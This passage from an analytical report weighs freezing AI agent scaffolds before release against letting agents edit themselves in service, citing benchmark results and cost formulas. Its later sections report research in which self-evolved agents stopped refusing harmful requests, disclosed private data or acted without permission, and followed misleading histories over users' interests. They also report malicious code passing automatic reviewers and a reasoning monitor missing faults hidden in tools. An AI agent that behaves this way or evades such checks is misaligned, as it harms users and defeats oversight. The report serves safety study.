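The first three rows are held-out results. The scaffold led by 7.7 points on new examples from the datasets used in the search and by 2.9 points on new datasets. A developer who doesn't know exactly what users will ask should expect a lead closer to 2.9 points.

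In the mathematics test, the scaffold looks up solved problems that resemble the new one. Lee and colleagues report a gain of 4.7 points over the models without any lookup. They describe all five models as held out, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the scaffold, so only four were new. The average gain on those four was about five points, compared with three on GPT-OSS-20B. A standard lookup method gained 4.0 points over the same baseline without any scaffold search, so most of the benefit came from looking up examples.

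The TerminalBench-2 results have no held-out test, because the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues checked the code for strings copied from particular tasks. This check would expose memorized answers, but not a scaffold that was selected because it scored well by chance. The search started from Terminus-KIRA, already a strong scaffold, and with Opus the scaffold it found beat Terminus-KIRA by only about one and a half tasks.

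### One method, frozen and in service

The GEPA and Meta-Harness results don't show how much the agent would have gained by continuing to learn after release. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests the same method both with learning frozen before release and with learning continuing afterward. The method, ACE, maintains a "playbook" of short notes that the base model reads with each task. (Despite the shared surnames, this is a different group from the developers of the Darwin machine.)

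After a task, the model reviews the attempt and extracts lessons in one call, then turns them into a few new or revised notes in another. Ordinary code merges these notes into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each note has counters for how often it helped or misled the model. All the calls use the same base model, so the notes can't contain knowledge from a stronger one.

In the frozen mode, ACE builds its playbook in up to five passes over the training tasks, then uses it unchanged on the test tasks. In the in-service mode, the agent works through the test tasks in order and updates its playbook after each one is scored.

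The researchers ran some versions with *labels*, meaning the model could see correct answers when it extracted lessons, and others without. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to complete tasks in simulated apps such as email, and can see whether the code runs. The finance tests are FiNER, which involves tagging terms in company reports, and Formula, which requires calculations. The scores are percentages, averaged over each benchmark's measures.

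| Test | Base model | No playbook | Frozen, labels | Frozen, no labels | In service, labels | In service, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 | – | 59.5 |
| AppWorld | GPT-OSS-120B | 34.6 | 40.5 | 39.4 | – | 42.2 |
| AppWorld, normal tasks only | GPT-5.1 | 54.2 | 60.2 | 61.3 | – | 65.8 |
| Finance | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 72.9 |
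| Finance | GPT-OSS-120B | 69.1 | 81.2 | 76.9 | – | 77.8 |
| Finance | GPT-5.1 | 73.3 | 82.8 | 77.4 | – | 77.1 |
| FiNER only | Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5 | 64.9 | 64.2 | – | 63.6 |

When neither mode had labels, learning in service did better in four rows and worse in three, with an average advantage of 0.8 points. It did better in all three AppWorld rows, by 2.3 to 4.5 points.

The more realistic comparison gives labels only to the frozen version, because developers can pay for correct answers before release and a deployed agent seldom gets any. In that comparison, the frozen playbook scores 1.3 to 9.0 points higher than the in-service version in every finance row, and 0.1, 1.7 and 5.6 points lower on AppWorld. Zhang and colleagues' finance results therefore contradict their statement that the in-service version of ACE reliably performs best across all the models.

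The quality of the feedback probably explains much of the difference. In AppWorld, the agent can see that something went wrong when its program crashes. A wrong label on a financial term produces no error message, so the agent may record a mistake as a lesson. On FiNER, DeepSeek scored 67.3% when it learned in service without labels, 3.4 points lower than with no playbook. Dynamic Cheatsheet, the older note-keeping method, lowered every tested model's finance score by 3.5 to 8.2 points when it ran in service without labels.

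The DeepSeek agent that scored 59.5% on AppWorld started with a playbook built from the training tasks, so its score reflects both the developers' search before release and the agent's continued learning in service. Starting from an empty playbook, the agent scored 56.1%, slightly below the frozen version without labels.

With continued learning, the agent's success rate was lower on AppWorld's normal tasks (69.6%, compared with 75.0% with the frozen playbook) but higher on the harder "challenge" tasks (66.0%, compared with 54.4%). The published percentages fit 168 normal tasks and 417 challenge tasks, which would mean nine fewer successes on the first set and 48 more on the second. Over all 585 tasks, the success rate would rise from 60.3% to 67.0%. The published average shows a smaller advantage for continued learning because it gives both sets equal weight, and because half of it comes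 from a stricter measure that credits a scenario only if the agent completes every variation of it.

This gain of almost seven points is the strongest evidence here that freezing can substantially reduce performance. However, AppWorld's tasks come in groups of variations on the same scenario, so an agent that learns in service can use what it learned from one variation on the next, which a frozen agent can't do. The figure therefore overstates the loss from freezing for users whose tasks have little in common.

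The design also biases the in-service score downward, because the score includes the early tasks, before the agent has learned much, and the agent sees each task only once. An agent that served the same user for months might do better than these averages suggest, but it would also have more chances to damage its notes. In one AppWorld run with Dynamic Cheatsheet, the sheet had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy stood at 66.7%. At the next update the model rewrote the sheet in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent without notes. Freezing the agent before that update would have preserved the better sheet. ACE avoids such collapses by changing individual notes instead of rewriting the whole playbook.

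At least on AppWorld, a better search before release can recover more than freezing loses. In the same test with DeepSeek, GEPA's frozen prompt scored 46.4%, 13 points below ACE's frozen playbook, while ACE's two modes differed by about two points on average.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) presents a successor to ACE that also learns how to build such a playbook. The paper reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts, and 4% to 7% less degradation when developers move the playbook from a strong model to a weak one. In Lee and colleagues' classification test, however, the successor scored 40.0% and ACE 40.9%.

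### How many tasks repay a search

Suppose an agent solves a share p of its tasks, each solved task is worth v dollars, and each attempt costs c. After a search that costs F, the success rate is higher by Δp and the cost per task by Δc. Each task now yields an extra Δp·v − Δc on average, so the search has paid for itself after

N = F / (Δp·v − Δc)

tasks. For the Darwin machine's SWE-bench search, F is $22,000 and Δp is 0.30. If a solved task is worth $5 and the new agent costs no more to run, N is 22,000 / 1.50, or about 14,700 tasks.

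The assumptions in that example are generous. A team that already has a good scaffold might gain five points instead of 30, which raises N to 88,000. If the new agent also costs 10 cents more per task, N rises to about 147,000. If it costs 25 cents more, the search never pays for itself.

Prompt searches can break even much sooner. GEPA's six searches with GPT-4.1 mini cost about $14 each and gained 12.2 points on average. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents and running costs don't change, N is about 1,200. But F should also include the cost of preparing the tasks and reviewing the result. For HotpotQA, GEPA used 450 training and validation questions with known answers. If each question cost a dollar to prepare, F would rise to $464 and N to about 38,000.

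In a cost test on AppWorld, ACE's longer playbook more than doubled the input per task, from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and in a test with GPT-5.1, 92% of ACE's input qualified for this discount. Caching reduces the added cost per task, Δc, but does not necessarily eliminate it.

El and colleagues found that agents designed by Meta Agent Search broke even after about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU when the search ignored previous designs. The agents never broke even on the other two benchmarks or with the other versions of the search.

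The closeness of 15,000 to 14,700 is a coincidence, since the second figure depends on an assumed value of $5 per task. El and colleagues assumed no value. They looked for the point at which the designed agent's total cost per correct answer, including the search, falls below that of the best hand-designed agent. This is the same formula with v set to c/p, the amount that the old agent spends per correct answer. If the new agent has success rate p′ and cost c′, the formula becomes

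N = F / (c·p′/p − c′).

The denominator is positive only if the cost per task rises by a smaller percentage than the success rate. On MGSM, the success rate rose by 35%, from 38.4% to 51.8%, but the search still never recovered its cost. The new agent must therefore have cost at least about 35% more per question.

This standard makes sense when a developer can check answers cheaply, because the developer could buy more attempts from the old agent instead of building a better one. El and colleagues restrict it to such domains. When nobody can check the answers, a correct one may be worth far more than it costs to produce, and the search then pays for itself sooner.

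Freezing compares better with runtime self-editing as the number of users grows, because one search serves all of them. A developer who ships one frozen scaffold to 100 customers needs only 147 tasks from each to reach 14,700. If every customer's agent ran the same kind of search, each customer would need 14,700 tasks. Learning in service therefore has to be much cheaper than the Darwin machine to be worthwhile for most customers. ACE shows that this is possible, since its in-service run on FiNER cost $2.90 in tokens, compared with $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

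### What developers cannot know in advance

A search before release can improve how an agent edits files, checks its work or looks for documents. It cannot find the command that runs the tests in a private codebase, a customer's preferred format for invoices, or the fact that an internal service recently began rejecting a certain request. Some of this information exists before release but the customer may not share it, and some changes afterwards.

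A frozen scaffold can still read such facts. Meta-Harness tested its scaffold on nine new datasets without changing the code the search had produced, but it added labelled examples from each dataset to the scaffold's memory before the test. The mathematics scaffold uses fixed rules to choose which solved problems to show the model, and its owner could add problems to the collection without changing those rules. Developers can therefore search for a good way to use local information without having it themselves. Someone still has to supply it, and a customer may not know which facts the agent lacks until it fails.

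Customers could also run the search themselves on past tasks from their own systems, and freeze the result before deploying the agent. The search would capture stable facts about a codebase or a set of forms. Customers would need enough past tasks with known outcomes, and enough future tasks to repay the cost. Even with the 30-point gain and each solved task worth $5, a company with 2,000 tasks a year would earn back only $3,000 of a $22,000 search in the first year. A prompt search or an ACE playbook would be affordable, but would go out of date when the company's systems changed.

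Zhang and colleagues note that people can read ACE's notes and delete individual ones that are outdated or that privacy law requires them to remove. Deleting notes is easier when each customer's notes are in a separate file than when a developer has merged lessons from many customers into one shared release.

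## What each kind of restriction would forgo

The strictest rule against self-editing bans all automated search for better scaffolds, even in the laboratory. A milder rule allows search but fixes the *modifier*, the agent that writes the edits, so that improved agents never edit their successors. Another lets developers search however they like before release but then requires them to freeze the best scaffold. Another freezes the scaffold but lets the agent change a store of facts or notes after release. All of these rules let an agent write temporary scripts during a task, provided that developers reset the agent afterwards.

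### The cost of each rule for the Darwin machine

The Darwin machine gained 30 points on its 200 SWE-bench tasks and 24 on its 50 Polyglot exercises. The table shows how many of those points it would have missed under each rule.

| Rule | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| No automated search | up to 30, less what engineers supply | up to 24, less what engineers supply |
| Search with a fixed modifier | 11 | 10 |
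| Any search before release, then freezing | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen scaffold with a writable store | 0 | 0 |

A total ban seems to forgo more than any other restriction, but the loss depends on whether people have already built a good scaffold for the task. On SWE-bench a ban would have forgone nothing, because a team could have matched the evolved agent by downloading the human-built OpenHands. The evolved agent clearly beat Aider on Polyglot, so a ban would have forgone a gain there. The loss is probably largest on new kinds of task, for which nobody has built a good scaffold yet. A ban would also forgo the gains from prompt searches that take little compute, like GEPA's, unless engineers wrote equally detailed prompts by hand.

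Freezing the scaffold would forgo no gain in this experiment, because Zhang and colleagues did all their searching before deployment. The figure for the writable store is also zero, because any benefit from notes would appear only after deployment, which the experiment did not include.

### How uncertain the 11 points are

The 11 points are 22 tasks out of 200. If we treat the two scores as independent, chance in the tasks alone gives the difference a standard error of

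√((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.39 × 0.61) / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. Repeated searches also end at different scores. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and if both SWE-bench searches varied by that much, the standard error of the difference would rise to about 5.9. A 95% interval then runs from about −1 to 23 points. This is a rough figure. Both agents attempted the same tasks, which should narrow the interval, but nobody repeated the SWE-bench searches, and they may vary more than the Polyglot ones did. The Polyglot comparison points the same way, so the effect is probably not zero.

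Eleven points is too high an estimate of what a developer would lose under a rule that kept the modifier fixed, for two reasons. The full search cost about twice as much as the fixed-modifier search, so some of the difference may come from the larger budget. The fixed modifier was also the starting agent, which was deliberately crude. A developer who had to keep the modifier fixed would pick a good one, as Meta-Harness did when it used an unmodified Claude Code to write all its candidates. Letting the modifier improve would then add less.

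### Agents on changing streams of tasks

The figures of zero loss from freezing come from a benchmark that could not have detected a loss. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) points out that agent benchmarks typically give each task to a fresh agent, even when many tasks share an environment, such as a code repository. An agent that learned something useful about Django on one task could not use it on the next. The paper proposes selecting tasks that share an environment and presenting them as a stream in random order. Freezing should reduce performance more in that setting, especially when a deployment is long, the environment changes, or the tasks differ from those that developers used in their search.

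*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that learned as they went with an agent that never changed. The tasks came from six benchmarks, including AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified, with 50 tasks from each. The learning agents were not given the correct answers, so they relied on execution results and their own judgement. They were tested in three arrangements. In the first, the agent kept a separate memory for each benchmark. In the second, it used one memory and worked through the benchmarks in a fixed order. In the third, the tasks from all the benchmarks were shuffled together.

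ACE, ReasoningBank and A-Mem keep notes, and A-Mem also links related memories. AutoSkill saves reusable skills. With GPT-5.4, the unchanging agent's average score was 45.8%. The table shows how each method changed that average, in percentage points, over three task orders.

| Method | Separate memories | Benchmarks in order | Tasks shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | +1.3 | −1.3 | −3.4 |
| A-Mem | +1.9 | +2.5 | +4.6 |
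| ReasoningBank | −1.6 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| AutoSkill | −3.0 | −2.1 | −1.9 |

The unchanging agent beat eight of these twelve combinations. A fifth method rewrites the system prompt, skills and memory together, which makes it the closest to full self-editing in service. It scored 45.6% with separate memories, almost the same as with no learning.

Even the best result, A-Mem's gain of 4.6 points, is doubtful. It comes almost entirely from Tau2, a set of telephone-company support conversations, where A-Mem's score rose from 50% to 76% with a standard deviation of 21.6 points between runs. Without Tau2, the gain is 0.4 points. The baseline also appears to have been run only once, so a bad run on Tau2 would have inflated every method's gain there.

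The AppWorld results are harder to attribute to chance. All twelve combinations scored 1.7 to 11.7 points below the unchanging agent's 44.6%. AppWorld came first in the fixed order, so the agent started it with an empty memory, as it did with separate memories. The two arrangements' AppWorld scores should therefore differ only by chance, and for every method they differed by at most 2.3 points, which is less than most of the losses.

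In ACE's own evaluation, by contrast, DeepSeek gained almost seven points on AppWorld when it kept learning in service. The agents in AgentStream started with an empty memory and saw only 50 AppWorld tasks, so they had much less repetition to learn from.

Yan and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-5.4, and found that learning was most reliable across them with separate memories. The weakest model's performance fell on balance, and a middling model gained more than a stronger one. No method was best in every case, so a developer would have to test each combination of model and method before relying on it.

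The frozen agent in these tests was also plain. A developer who follows the rule of searching for a good scaffold and then freezing it would ship a better agent, so the study probably overstates the performance lost under that rule.

The case for letting agents learn while deployed may be stronger in changing environments. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested 20 models in 18 interactive environments that change over time. Experience from earlier tasks improved performance, but the agents struggled to keep it current, and some failed even when their records were correct. A frozen agent with a writable store could also gain from such experience, but it would have the same trouble keeping its notes current.

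Some differences between tasks call for a choice of settings instead of continuous editing. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed weeks of real news, market data and social-media posts to agents that had to act only occasionally. The best way for an agent to decide when to act varied with the task and sometimes with the model. A single frozen schedule would therefore suit some customers badly, but developers could ship several schedules and let customers choose.

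### Whether a growing scaffold escapes diminishing returns

Measurements over a few dozen tasks could miss a loss that grows over time. If each edit makes further edits possible, freezing an agent forgoes the next improvement and all those that would have followed from it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, set out when this could happen.

Let the quality of an agent's work start at V₀ on a scale with a ceiling of B, and let ηₜ be the expected gain in round t. The gains cannot add up to more than the room that is left:

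η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

If the rounds go on forever, the gains must shrink towards zero. An agent at 50% with a ceiling of 80% could gain five points a round for at most six rounds unless the ceiling rose.

The tools and tests around a model limit which changes to a program the agent can make and check. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that rewriting the scaffold can raise that limit. For example, an agent might write a script that runs one test in isolation and keep it for later rounds. It could then verify patches it previously couldn't check, even though the model is the same. If new tools keep expanding what the agent can do and check, its gains may not diminish for some time.

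The escape is only temporary, because the argument also assumes that the model's fixed weights W set a final ceiling V*(W) that no scaffold the model could build would exceed. The three researchers acknowledge that neither this assumption nor the claim that rewriting extends an agent's reach has been proved. The argument also gives no value for V*(W), which matters because an agent already close to its ceiling would lose almost nothing by freezing, while one far below it might lose a great deal. Even if the set of reachable changes keeps growing, the gains can shrink.

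Their data don't answer the question. They ran mini-SWE-agent for up to four rounds on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, scoring each patch by the share of tests it passed. With Claude Sonnet, the average improvement in a task's best score fell from 15.6 points in the first revision to 6.8 in the second and 2.9 in the third. But solved tasks count as zero improvement in later rounds, so the average would fall anyway, and the scaffold never changed. The amount of changed code also tended to shrink from one commit to the next in 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, as it did in 9,395 sessions by programmers from before AI tools.

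Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to test the idea but have not run it. It would hold the model fixed and give the agent four scaffolds in turn: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. For each scaffold, researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the idea is right, better tools should raise that share, and the share could level off and then rise again within a run only when the agent writes its own tools. If the share stays the same with every scaffold, the tools do not expand the range of tasks the agent can solve.

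Earlier results are mixed. The Darwin machine kept improving after the version with a fixed modifier levelled off, as the argument implies, but its larger budget may explain the difference. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues traced, most of the gain came from one early update, although the agent rewrote its scaffold throughout.

Even if the argument is correct, the agent's reach would still grow if developers searched for a scaffold before release and then froze it, because they could start each search from the scaffold they last released. It would grow from one release to the next, more slowly than if the agent edited itself every day.

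### Safety losses after self-editing

Unrestricted editing also has drawbacks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two agents refused harmful programming requests before and after they improved at ordinary coding. One agent collected strategies from three rounds of work on SWE-bench Verified. The other got a new workflow from AFlow after 20 rounds of search on HumanEval. Neither agent's model weights changed. The figures are percentages of harmful requests.

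| Change to the scaffold | Refused before | Refused after | Attack succeeded before | Attack succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved strategies (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4 | 54.4 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| New workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 83.1 |

These losses are large, and freezing alone would not have prevented them. Developers run searches like AFlow's before release, so a developer could have frozen and shipped the less safe workflow. Freezing does make a safety test more informative, because customers use the same version that developers tested, but developers still have to run the test.

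Shao and colleagues also gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks in which the agent could build a tool for a harmless job and reuse it in a riskier one. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. We can't tell from that rate alone how much harm reuse adds, because an agent that writes new code each time can make the same mistakes.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) compared self-editing agents directly with frozen ones. Three models worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The agents first did ordinary tasks and edited either their instructions, their procedures for handling memory, or their tools. The researchers then switched off editing and tested these agents on later tasks, alongside agents that had never edited themselves.

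The edited agents completed 47.2% of the 720 tests and the frozen agents 35.7%. The edited agents also had 316 safety failures, such as disclosing private details or acting without permission, while the frozen agents had none because the researchers searched for tests that the frozen agent would pass safely and the edited one would fail. Across all the candidate tests tried during that search, the edited agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the frozen agents in 833 (24.3%). This difference of 7.9 points is a better measure of the added risk than 316 against zero, though it also comes from a search for failures and may overstate the harm in ordinary use. The gain in completed tasks was measured on the 720 selected tests.

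Edits to tools led to the most failures, at 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for edits to instructions and 37.1% for edits to memory. Failure rates also varied widely between models. After memory edits, Grok 4.3 failed 18.8% of the tests and Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0%.

A writable store of notes can be unsafe even when the tools and instructions stay frozen. The saved strategies that cut one agent's refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% were only text. Plain records can also do harm. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of what an agent had done and how people had rated it, then gave the agent a new request. In one case, a medical assistant with a record of successful reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that put past ratings ahead of the user's or the company's interests in more than 60%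 of cases. No model did so without the history. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in practice.

A warning to treat memories only as reference helped somewhat. It raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% and lowered the average rate of unsafe answers with the misleading histories from 71.8% to 51.4%. Limiting the memory store to facts a customer has checked, such as test commands and invoice formats, should be safer than letting the agent record its own successes, but these experiments did not test this.

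### Release delays and reviewed edits

Under a freezing rule, an improvement has to wait for the next release. Suppose that useful edits would raise an agent's success rate by r points a week, that developers release a new scaffold every T weeks, and that testing and review take d weeks. The frozen agent then trails an agent that edits itself immediately by an average of

r(T/2 + d)

points. If r is one point, T is four weeks and d is one week, the average shortfall is three points. With weekly releases it falls to 1.5. These values are invented, and r is the uncertain one. In the AgentStream tests with GPT-5.4, learning in service brought no gain on average, and with r at zero the delay costs nothing.

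Delay matters more when something breaks. If an outside service changes its interface and an agent that handles 100 tasks a day starts failing on a tenth of them, an average wait of three weeks means 210 failed tasks. Developers would probably make an emergency release instead, but only if they knew about the fault, and they may not be able to see into a customer's private system.

Reviewed edits are a middle course in which the agent proposes changes while in service, and each change takes effect only after a person or an automatic check approves it. In the formula, T becomes almost zero and only d remains. With a one-day review and the same gain of a point a week, the average shortfall is about 0.14 points. Review would avoid most of the loss from freezing, but it would take up the reviewer's time.

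Much then depends on how well the reviewers work, and the evidence on automatic reviewers is not reassuring. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and had six models turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the time. When told explicitly to check whether a project was safe, that model refused 69.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 68.5%, so roughly three in ten malicious projects still got through. Shao and colleagues also propose scanning each new tool for weaknesses and having a model check it again before reuse, but did not test this.

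Monitoring an agent while it works can catch some of what a review misses. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads Kimi K2.5's reasoning before the model answers. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten of the failures that came from edited instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from edited tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. One tool in their tests, for instance, hid sensitive details only if the agent turned on a setting, which a person reading the code could have spotted. Human review therefore seems most worthwhile for edits to tools.

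Approved edits may still turn out badly, so developers also need to be able to undo them. The survey by Ren and colleagues describes an algorithm from the 1990s that used backtracking to undo a program's changes to itself unless they led to faster rewards over the long term. A modern version would need to measure safety as well as success, or it would keep a change that completes more tasks by skipping a permission check.

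Reviewing edits one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks tie new assessments largely to training events, such as a finished training run, so a scaffold could change a great deal between assessments. A release is an obvious time to repeat the full set of safety tests, but with reviewed edits developers would have to schedule the tests themselves, for example after every 20 approved changes, and compare the current agent with a frozen copy of the version they first released.
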